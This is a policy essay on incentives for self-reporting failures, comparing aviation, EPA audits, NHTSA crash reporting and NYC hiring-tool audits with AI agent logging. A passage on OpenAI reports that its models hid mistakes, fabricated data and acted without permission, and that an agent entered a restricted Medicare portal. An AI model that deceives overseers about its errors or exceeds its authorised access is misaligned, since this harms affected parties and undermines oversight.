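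The deadline also gives pilots little reason to avoid finding out about their mistakes. *Time to file a NASA report*, from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that an earlier version of the rule counted the ten days from the flight itself. Now a pilot who first learns of a mistake a month later gets ten days from then, unless the pilot ignored obvious signs of it. Under the Justice Department's policy on corporate crime, by contrast, the time limit doesn't start for a company that avoids finding out.

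Boldmethod, a flight-training website, puts the number of reports at more than 1.5 million, so pilots and other aviation workers clearly trust the system enough to use it. Its effect on safety is harder to establish. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for measuring how well the system worked.

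### Fifteen reports, then 980

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what people had written in their incident reports. Christensen (2007), in a presentation for the regulator, says that there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001.

Denmark's new law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and some other aviation workers to report incidents, and they can face a fine if they don't. In return, a controller who reports within 72 hours gets immunity from prosecution and discipline. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists accidents, deliberate sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse as exceptions. The employer can still retrain a controller or take them off duty if safety requires it. Reports are confidential, and anyone who breaches that confidentiality commits an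 offense.

In the first year, Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's paper for the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, counts 3,617 reports from the whole industry in 2002, about 24% of them from air traffic control. Reports about flight operations, which pilots had already been filing under the old system, rose by only about 75%.

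The jump from 15 to 980 reports is weak evidence about the effect of immunity alone, because Denmark introduced immunity, the duty to report and new categories of report together. Reports of aircraft coming too close together only about tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Much of the rest concerned smaller matters, such as technical faults and minor deviations.

Cases where people lost protection, or discovered they had never had it, are more informative. Danish reports halved after the regulator had to reveal their contents. The Netherlands prosecuted three controllers after a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its takeoff at Amsterdam in 1998 because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Flight International dates the prosecution to 2000. The court found the controllers partly to blame but didn't punish them. Incident reports still fell by half, according to Moxon, who cites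 the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol. Neither country had changed what people were supposed to report, so they apparently reported less because reporting had become riskier.

The number of reports says little about safety, however, because it depends on both how often things go wrong and how often people report them. Here are two invented histories that would each produce 15 reports of aircraft coming too close before the Danish law and 45 after it:

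| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety improved | 60 incidents, 25% reported | 50 incidents, 90% reported |
| Safety got worse | 20 incidents, 75% reported | 50 incidents, 90% reported |

Telling these apart would require a count of incidents that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as one from radar recordings. The GAIN group warns that a rise in reports doesn't mean safety has declined, and that a lack of reports doesn't mean an operation is safe. Dekker and Laursen are more optimistic and write that systems without punishment produce more reports "and by extension, more learning". But people learn only if somebody studies the reports. Denmark's air traffic service set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists to study them, and the regulator acted on a pattern of near-intrusions onto runways. This makes it plausible that safety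 improved, but doesn't show by how much.

Aviation is also a better test of whether protection makes people report problems than of whether it makes them look for problems. A controller who watches two aircraft come too close already knows what happened and only has to decide whether to report it. When an AI agent wrongly refuses a refund, possibly no employee saw it, and the Friday reviewer can't report the error, even with immunity, if he hasn't opened the log.

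### A discount for polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties more for companies that look for their own violations. Its penalties have two parts. One takes back the money the company saved by breaking the law, and the other, the "gravity" part, depends on how serious the violation was. Under the Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, the EPA waives the entire gravity part if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit or compliance program and then reports it. If the company finds the violation some other way and reports it, the EPA waives 75% of the gravity part.

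The company must report the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, and before a regulator would probably have found it anyway. It usually has 60 days to fix the violation. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. The EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the conditions, even if it found the violation by chance. The 21 days start once anyone who works for the facility, from a director to an outside agent, has good objective grounds to suspect a violation, so managers can't postpone the deadline by staying uninformed.

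The EPA gives no discount for violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. If lawmakers copied this condition for AI agents, it would cause trouble, because a deployer that had to keep and check its logs would get no discount for reporting what it found in them.

The Audit Policy is still in force. EPA's *Reinforcing a Compliance First Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, a December 2025 memo, tells staff to put quick compliance first. JD Supra's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* describes the policy as an important part of the new approach. The law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (2026) criticizes the memo as vague and for not protecting companies' audits from being used against them.

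### What companies confessed to

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short. The EPA has pointed to such numbers as proof of success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined what companies had disclosed by comparing about 3,400 violations from 137 Audit Policy cases with those that the EPA had found in its ordinary work between 1994 and 1999.

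| | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in the EPA's own proceedings; $527,236 in court |

A few huge cases make up much of the Audit Policy data. The telephone company GTE alone disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation per case, more than 70% still concerned missing reports or paperwork. Such paperwork can matter, since firefighters need to know where acid is stored, but companies rarely disclosed actual pollution.

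Pfaff and Sanchirico offer an explanation. Let F be the full fine, x the share the EPA waives for reporting, and p the chance that the EPA would find the violation on its own. Reporting costs the company (1 − x)F for certain and silence costs pF on average, so reporting is cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p, whatever the size of the fine.

The EPA waived the gravity part of GTE's fine, which was $2.38 million, or about 98% of the total. The rest was the $52,264 GTE had saved by not filing its paperwork, so reporting made sense if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. But if a factory has put off buying expensive pollution controls and the savings make up 60% of its fine, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 60%. The policy therefore gives the weakest encouragement to companies that profited most from breaking the law.

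Pfaff and Sanchirico couldn't test this properly because they knew how the fine was divided in only a few cases. They also consider the possibility that companies confess to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. A third possibility is that some companies audit themselves, fix the serious problems and tell nobody, in which case the policy's records would miss its best results. In an earlier paper, *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed tying fines to how hard a company had investigated. They argued that a company needn't disclose anything to deserve a lower fine, as long as the reduction makes up for the extra risk its own investigation created.

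### Who comes forward, and what they get for it

In earlier research, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for attention. Toffel and Short sum up this and similar work by saying that companies are most likely to report themselves when they fear getting caught.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares 551 companies that used the Audit Policy with 551 that regulators had caught breaking environmental law, and finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. The comparison group may explain this, because companies that got caught had probably faced many inspections, which would make it hard to detect any effect of inspections on disclosure. The study, too, finds that companies mostly disclosed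 reporting failures. It also finds that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

A second benefit of confessing seems to be fewer inspections. Toffel and Short found this after disclosures under the Clean Air Act, especially at facilities with good records. The economist Sarah Stafford found the same after disclosures about hazardous waste, but in her data the facilities with poor records gained more. If Stafford is right, a company with something to hide could reduce its inspections by confessing to missing paperwork. Her article, *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, notes that the EPA's only formal evaluation of the policy was a 1999 survey of a small number of companies that had used it and chose to answer.

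Toffel and Short found that facilities had better compliance records after disclosing a violation. In a later paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), they also found fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, on average. This is the best sign that companies that report themselves also watch more closely. But a company whose new managers have decided to clean up would probably both report violations and pollute less, even if the EPA offered no discount.

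### Dana's objection

Many states went further than the EPA. Some companies, such as the brewer Coors in Colorado, received large fines after discovering and reporting unlawful emissions. State lawmakers responded with two kinds of protection. Audit privilege keeps a company's environmental audit out of court, even if no lawyer oversaw it. Immunity removes the penalty for violations that the company finds, reports and corrects.

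In *The Perverse Incentives of Environmental Audit Immunity* (1996), the law professor David Dana argued that protecting companies that report their own violations weakens their incentives to prevent them. Suppose a factory can run its filters for $50,000 a year or break the law by leaving them off. The fine is $200,000, including $50,000 to recover the savings, and the factory has a 40% chance of getting caught. Leaving the filters off costs $80,000 on average, so the factory runs them. If the state then grants complete immunity, which waives the whole fine, the factory can leave the filters off for a year, spend $10,000 on an audit, report itself and switch them on. This saves it $40,000 but exposes the neighbors to a year of pollution.

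The EPA's version mostly blocks this trick, because the factory still has to pay back the $50,000 it saved. With the audit, breaking the law costs $60,000, which is more than running the filters. But if Pfaff and Sanchirico's explanation is right, the remaining penalty also discourages companies from confessing to serious pollution. A regulator that wants more confessions has to give up some deterrence, and the formula doesn't determine how much.

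The main reply to Dana is that companies can't fix problems they haven't found. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, by Guerrero and Innes (2008), tested both views with data on toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003. By their count, 20 states had both privilege and immunity laws, four had only privilege laws and two had only immunity laws.

Privilege was associated with lower emissions, by about 16% of the average in one model and 8% in another. Complete immunity was associated with higher emissions, by about 12% and 4.5% respectively. Guerrero and Innes kept both conclusions in the published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013). For the 20 states that had adopted both protections, the effects nearly cancel out, leaving emissions about 4% lower in either model. Dana therefore seems to have been right about complete immunity but too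 pessimistic about privilege.

These results fit the theory fairly well. Privilege gives a company less reason to fear its own audit, but a company that pollutes is still penalized if the regulator finds out independently, so it has a reason to prevent violations. But the factories reported their own emissions, so some of the differences could reflect how carefully they counted.

A state's audit privilege may also fail in federal court. When the federal government sued under the Clean Air Act, a court refused to let the defendants rely on Texas's audit privilege, because the state law didn't bind federal courts. Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits* explains that the court relied heavily on the EPA's opposition to such laws. A company that operates across the country would be unwise to count on one state's privilege to protect candid audits.

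### The cars that report themselves

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes where the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For driver assistance, where a human is still responsible for driving, it covers only more serious crashes. NHTSA offers no leniency to companies in return for reporting. It can fine them for failing to report, and it uses the reports to decide what to investigate.

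The agency amended the order in August 2021, 2023 and 2025. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and the 2025 amendment gave them five. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the only sign of severity was that a vehicle needed towing. The number of reports could therefore fall after 2025 even if the roads were no safer.

A company has to report a crash once it has notice of it. NHTSA defines notice to include unconfirmed information from any source, such as a customer complaint or a news story. But the order doesn't require cars to be able to send crash data to their makers. Some can, like the Tesla in Key Largo that sent its data within minutes. The maker of a car without a data link may hear about a crash only if the owner complains, and owners don't always know or say whether the system was on.

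In roughly the first ten months of reporting, companies reported 392 driver-assistance crashes, including 273 from Tesla and 90 from Honda. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare companies, because a manufacturer with advanced data recording and telemetry may report more crashes than one that relies on ordinary complaints. It also hadn't adjusted the figures for the number of vehicles or the distance they had driven. Tesla had many cars on the road with these features, so the totals don't show whether its system was more dangerous than its rivals'.

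Here is how badly a comparison could go wrong, with invented figures for two companies whose cars drive the same distance:

| | Company with telemetry | Company without |
|---|---|---|
| Real crashes | 100 | 200 |
| Share the company learns about | 90% | 20% |
| Crashes it reports | 90 | 40 |

The company with telemetry has half as many crashes but reports more than twice as many. If newspapers and customers rank companies by these totals, it will rank worse because it collected more data. It could halve its count by making its cars safer, which is expensive, or by collecting less data. Carmakers have good commercial reasons to collect data, so the order has probably not caused many of them to stop. A deployer that gets little use out of its agent's logs would find them easier to give up, so AI incident-reporting laws could lead such deployers to keep fewer logs if officials publish raw totals.

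Good data doesn't guarantee honest reports either. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of the whole event, but its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Regulators saw the full video anyway. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

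### Who else might tell

| | Who receives the report | What the reporter gains | Who else could reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pilots | NASA, which can't punish them | No fine or suspension | Controllers and other pilots |
| Danish controllers | Their employer's investigators and the regulator, under a duty of secrecy | Immunity from prosecution and discipline | Pilots, who must also report |
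| Polluters under the Audit Policy | The EPA, which sets the fine | 75% or 100% off the gravity part | Inspectors, employees and neighbors |
| Carmakers | NHTSA, which can investigate them | Nothing beyond avoiding a fine for silence | Police, owners and reporters |

It helps to have an independent body receive the reports, but Denmark managed without a complete outsider like NASA. Its regulator receives them, and the law bars officials from prosecuting people based on what they reported. In both countries, people believed the promise of protection. The EPA, by contrast, decides the penalty for violations that companies disclose to it, and companies mostly reported paperwork violations. The comparison is rough because a pilot's mistake usually saves the pilot no money, while a factory's violation may have saved it a lot.

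The protection that worked was also narrow. Pilots and controllers can still be penalized if they caused an accident or deliberately broke the law. Among the state laws on polluters, privilege was associated with lower emissions, while complete immunity, taken by itself, was associated with higher emissions.

The chance of being caught anyway may matter most, because without it the reporter gains nothing from leniency. Under the Danish rules, a pilot must report a controller's mistake. That report won't incriminate the controller as long as the controller files one too, so the controller takes a risk by staying silent. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), a theoretical study of the Audit Policy, similarly concludes that self-policing can reduce the cost of government inspections but can't replace them, because companies need a reason to fear not reporting.

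The kettle retailer is unlikely to be caught, because each customer knows about only one refusal and has no duty to tell anyone, and an inspector is unlikely to visit. Letting the retailer report its mistakes in confidence and without penalty would therefore save it almost nothing, and it would still have to refund the £34,000. The same offer would be worth more to a company whose agent pays invoices, because its bank and suppliers have their own records of every payment.

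## Are AI deployers looking away already?

There is much less evidence about AI deployers than about banks, pilots or polluters. The best evidence concerns software that scores job applicants. This software is simpler than an AI agent, but it puts employers in a similar position, because testing it for bias may produce evidence for a discrimination claim.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias each year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell applicants about the tool. Violations cost between $500 and $1,500 a day.

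The audit compares how the tool treats different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The "impact ratio" for women is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.7. The city sets no minimum, so the employer could post that figure and keep using the tool. But federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city is therefore asking employers to publish a number that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use against them.

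In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not hiring there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues can't tell which of the other 373 employers the law covers, so they don't accuse them of breaking it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how much weight its recruiters give a score.

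Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or decided not to publish a bad result. When the researchers emailed the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

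A later search found more audits, but still few. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of hours of searching had turned up 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of it may fall outside the city's definition.

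Deployers can easily avoid looking by deciding that the law doesn't apply to them. An employer can tell its recruiters to treat a hiring tool's score as one factor among several, and it then has no duty to find out whether the tool is biased. Like the refund retailer that chose in May to keep no logs, such an employer probably isn't willfully blind.

Some employers responded by cutting back on automated hiring tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others avoided the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. These employers gave up the tools rather than using them and choosing not to know what they did. A duty to examine AI can therefore lead deployers to use it less, as well as to examine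 it less.

### Paid for and never posted

The strongest sign that liability matters comes from employers that audited their tools. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Another employer had posted an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but took it down before the students began their search.

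The results that employers did post also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold.

Fear of a lawsuit explains why an employer would hide a completed audit much better than cost or privacy does. The employer has already paid for the audit, and the summary contains only totals for large groups. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider breaking the city's law less risky than giving evidence to a plaintiff, though the researchers say their data can't prove this. Embarrassment could also explain the behavior, and the stories about reluctant clients come from a few people who sell audits.

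The city's weak enforcement meant that employers risked little by hiding an audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

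By a rough calculation, an employer had little to fear from the fines. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. If the employer has a one in 17 chance of getting caught, the expected fine is about $32,000. Suppose a bad audit could also expose it to a $2 million discrimination claim (an invented figure). Posting the audit then costs more than hiding it if posting raises the chance of paying that claim by more than about 1.6 percentage points. The one in 17 figure may be too high, because it comes from audits that employers had posted, and the city relied mainly on complaints to find the rest.

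These employers avoided reporting what they had found, but they didn't avoid finding it, which matches the research on corporate crime.

There is also some evidence that deployers are reluctant to look. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the New York law. One interviewee described clients who collected no data on applicants' ethnicity or gender "because it's sensitive" and then claimed that their tools couldn't be biased. Another client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Such gaps matter because many tools with good published ratios could fall below 0.8 if the audits counted applicants whose race or sex was missing, as Gerchick and colleagues show.

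But one auditor had clients who were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access once early results suggested a problem. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would have restricted access instead. These clients may have just been careful with personal data until they had a reason to share it.

After the comptroller's report, DLA Piper suggested that employers have outside lawyers review their audits under privilege and fix any gaps before the city finds them. The firm sells this kind of advice, which is sensible for an employer. Applicants may benefit if the employer repairs its tool, but they won't learn what the review found.

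### What agent products record

A company that buys an AI agent usually starts with whatever records the product keeps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Ten showed users a detailed trace of each action along with the model's reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed trace. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

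These counts may understate what the products can do. The researchers didn't test the agents, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments from the companies behind them, so some products may have features that their documentation leaves out. The counts may also overstate what deployers keep, because a trace on a screen isn't necessarily a stored log. An employee who watches every step today may be unable to review those steps next month. But the counts could understate what deployers keep if they add their own logging to products that have none.

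Outsiders also have trouble recognizing agents. Six of the 30 make their visits to websites look like those of a person using Chrome. Seven publish stable details that let a website identify them, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests with a code that websites can check. If the refund agent used an old password to enter the courier's system, the courier's records might therefore show only an ordinary browser. The courier would know that somebody had logged in, but would need the retailer's or the vendor's log to learn that it was an agent.

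A deployer therefore has less reason to fear that an outsider will expose its agent's mistakes, and that fear seems to be what makes companies report themselves.

Good data on deployers themselves is scarce. In a McKinsey survey cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents by mid-2025. In another survey, cited by Trout and colleagues, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a survey of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in which nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately.

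McKinsey sells advice on AI and Trout's company insures agents, so both have reasons to emphasize demand for their services. "Mature governance" also covers far more than logs, and the companies rated their own governance. No official survey seems to cover how many deployers store their agents' logs or how many entries anyone reads.

### When the vendor holds the log

Many deployers rent an agent that runs on the vendor's computers, so the contract determines who has the record. Suppose the kettle retailer discovers the Christmas error on 1 March, 46 days after the agent refused the first customer's return.

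| Contract terms | Who can find the other refusals from mid-January? |
|---|---|
| The vendor deletes logs after 30 days, and the retailer sees only monthly totals | Nobody |
| The vendor stores nothing, and the retailer keeps no copy | Nobody |
| The vendor keeps logs for a year, but the retailer has no right to see them | The vendor, if it agrees to look |
| The vendor sends the retailer a copy of every entry | The retailer |

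Only the last contract lets the retailer repay everyone without the vendor's help. The first three may look normal to a manager buying software, and the retailer could sign any of them without anyone there deciding not to look at what the agent does.

These contract terms could also determine what the law requires. The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, and the Act doesn't define control. In cases about lost evidence, American courts treat a contractual right to obtain records as control. If European courts did the same, an employer that negotiated access to its CV sorter's logs would have a duty to keep them, while one that signed the vendor's standard terms might not.

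The Act offsets this a little by requiring the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Data protection law in Britain and the EU also requires a vendor that handles personal data for another company to accept audits by that company. But those audits concern how the vendor treats the data, and wouldn't necessarily show whether the agent applied the right returns policy.

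New York's Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, although vendors often hold the data that auditors need. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that nondisclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked their access. One auditor called the vendor's cooperation one of the biggest obstacles to compliance and said they had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data.

The vendors refused because they worried about revealing proprietary systems and sensitive data, not because the employers feared liability. But that fear could make an employer give up easily. The employer ends up with nothing on file whether it preferred not to know or failed to persuade its vendor.

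Sometimes no single company could have a complete record. Staufer and colleagues use the example of Breeze, a set of business agents from the software company HubSpot. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use the agents, and the customers can't inspect the behavior of the underlying model, which comes from OpenAI. Even with every log HubSpot could provide, a deployer might not be able to work out why an agent made a particular mistake.

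Contracts are private, so nobody outside the industry can count how many have short retention periods or lack audit rights. Zero-retention terms are especially hard to interpret. A company may choose them to protect its customers' privacy, to keep its trade secrets from the vendor, or to avoid a court order like the one that made OpenAI save the conversations of customers without such terms.

### OpenAI's reports and the FTC

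The theory of strategic ignorance wouldn't predict how OpenAI behaved in 2026. On 16 September it published six reports of its models misbehaving during training or testing. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the incidents included attempts to hide mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission. OpenAI also promised to report such incidents more systematically. It introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

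By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed four more cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company rated two of them as "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened. It matters which was late, because late discovery suggests weak monitoring, while late disclosure suggests hesitation.

The same uncertainty surrounds a case involving OpenAI. On 18 June, one of its research models entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 September, 12 weeks later, OpenAI notified the government agency that runs Medicare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports the government's statement that the agent had accessed public and non-public files.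 OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest that some of the delay before the public heard about the breach arose inside the Australian government.

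Albanese counted the time from the breach. A company that expects blame for every week since an incident has a reason to find incidents quickly. If blame started only when the company discovered the breach, it would not be blamed for discovering it late.

The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR is the closest thing to a punishment for disclosure, but OpenAI's reports of 16 September probably didn't cause it. Although the agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, an FTC official said it had begun before an incident with an unreleased OpenAI model (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates its start to the summer.

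*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent two AI companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It could then compare what the companies told the public with what their own files say. A company with thorough incident files has more to hand over, including material that could help the company.

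The October coverage mentions no fine for any incident that OpenAI had disclosed. A group of state attorneys general sued the company on the day of the subpoenas, but they accused it of misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. So disclosure was followed by criticism and paperwork, but there is no good evidence that it led to a penalty.

Companies could still reasonably worry about the future. In early October a federal task force on superintelligence announced that AI companies must give notice of incidents immediately and fix them. Curi reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the task force. American pilots report to NASA, but AI companies are under orders from a body whose co-chair runs the agency investigating two of them. Curi's account mentions no protection for what the companies report.

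The inquiry into METR could give companies a reason to limit outside evaluators' access. Evaluators are useful because they look for failures that a company might miss or prefer not to find. But if the FTC can demand their files, a company that lets them in also creates evidence it doesn't control. The FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organizations later, and it is too early to tell whether companies will limit access as a result.

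OpenAI is an unusual example. It builds the models it uses, employs many people who study their failures, and was already under intense public scrutiny. Most of the incidents occurred while it was developing or testing models, so they are weak evidence of what a retailer with a refund agent would do. But they do show that a company may report serious failures even when the victim hasn't noticed. OpenAI may have reported them out of concern about safety, fear of a leak, or a wish to influence the rules that lawmakers were considering.

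### Cost, privacy and unfinished tools

Companies have several ordinary reasons to keep few logs or leave them unread. Each should produce somewhat different behavior.

| If the main reason is | The company would probably |
|---|---|
| Cost | Store plenty of logs but read few of them |
| Privacy | Delete names and messages but keep dates, decisions and reasons |
| Unfinished tools | Start logging when the vendor adds the feature |
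| Fear of liability | Keep records that help it and avoid those that could hurt it, whatever they cost |

Cost explains why logs go unread much better than it explains why they are missing. If the refund agent handled 1,000 cases a month and each log entry took up 20 kilobytes, a year of entries would fill about 240 megabytes, less than many phones use for a single app. Spending three minutes reading each entry would take 50 hours a month. An agent that saves screenshots would need far more storage, but reviewing its work would still probably cost more than storing it. The cost of review alone can lead a company to check far less, as it did when TD Bank limited its alerts to save on analysts.

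Privacy law is a better explanation for short retention. In Britain and the EU, a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs it. Customers can also ask for copies of their data, so a retailer with detailed transcripts has more to search through and hand over. But the law sets no general deadline for deleting logs, and it makes allowance for data that companies may need to defend legal claims. The retailer could delete each customer's message after a month and keep the order number, the refusal and the reason. That would still be personal data, but far less of it, and it would be enough to find and repay the 400 customers. A company that keeps nothing and cites privacy has probably not tried very hard to find a compromise like this.

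The tools are also new. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 agents they studied came out or gained major new abilities in 2024 or 2025. Vendors building products that fast may not have finished the logging. If that is the main reason logging is missing, the gap should shrink as the products mature, unless customers don't want logging.

Fear of liability is the hardest reason to detect, because a company acting on it would give one of the other three as its explanation. The New York employers that paid for audits and hid them are the best evidence of it, because the other reasons explain their behavior poorly. The missing demographic data is ambiguous, because it could also reflect real sensitivity about race and gender. The gaps in agent products seem mostly unrelated to deployers' liability, because the vendor designed the products and sells the same software to everyone.

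### Who wants the logs kept

Some companies face pressure in the other direction, because business customers often ask software vendors to prove that they meet recognized security standards. Staufer and colleagues found such standards in the documentation for 25 of the 30 agents. They also found that 25 of the 30 disclosed no internal safety test results. Vendors seem to produce the paperwork their customers demand, so deployers that insisted on good logs would probably get them.

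Insurers could also insist on seeing records, but most don't yet. Trout and colleagues explain that most of the risk from agents falls under older policies that don't mention AI, so insurers cover it without pricing it. Some insurers are now adding exclusions for AI. A company without cover has more reason to prevent accidents because it will pay for them itself, but no insurer will ask to see its records.

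Caution about agents is common even without such pressure. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. That fear could lead a company to monitor its agents closely, but it could equally make its lawyers nervous about what the monitoring would produce.

The most dependable reason for a company to keep logs is to defend itself against accusations. OpenAI could say that its model hadn't reached patients' records because it had logs to review. A company whose agent pays invoices needs logs for the same reason, in case a supplier claims that a payment never arrived. The kettle retailer has much less use for them, because its agent's mistakes saved it money and few customers complained. Logs are therefore likely to be best where someone else can challenge the company's account, and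 worst where the harm is small, spread across many people and profitable for the company.

None of these studies isolates liability as the cause of what deployers do. To do that, a researcher would need to know how much each company logged and read, and to compare companies that differed in legal exposure but used similar agents, faced similar costs and followed the same privacy rules. Vendors are in the best position to try this. They could check, for example, whether customers shortened their retention periods after a court ordered a competitor to hand over its logs, and whether companies already facing lawsuits did so more than others. But a vendor has little reason to publish the answer, because it would reveal which of its customers had something to hide.

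## Which rules would make looking the cheaper choice?

Lawmakers who want companies to look at what their AI agents do can penalize them for not looking, for example by having courts count a missing log against them. They can also reduce the legal risk of looking, for example by protecting companies from having their own test results used against them. Both kinds of rule fail if companies can comply without learning anything.

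Few of the rules that might help are in force, and several of those cover the companies that build AI models, not the ones that use agents. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on companies without logs | Academic proposal | Developers and deployers of agents |
| Texas defense for violations a company finds itself | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers and deployers |
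| Colorado's version of that defense | Repealed before it took effect; the replacement law starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers of tools used in hiring, lending and similar decisions |
| California's SB 53, on incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models |
| New York's RAISE Act, on incident reports | Signed in December 2025; starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models |
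| Federal cyber-incident reporting law | Enacted in 2022; the duty depends on a final rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA | Companies in critical infrastructure |
| RISE Act, on immunity for disclosure | Bill from June 2025, not passed | AI developers |
| Safe harbor for outside researchers | Academic proposal | People who test AI systems |
| New EU rules on AI liability | Withdrawn in 2025; some members of the European Parliament want them back | Providers and deployers |
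| Independent custody of logs | Proposal | Deployers and vendors |
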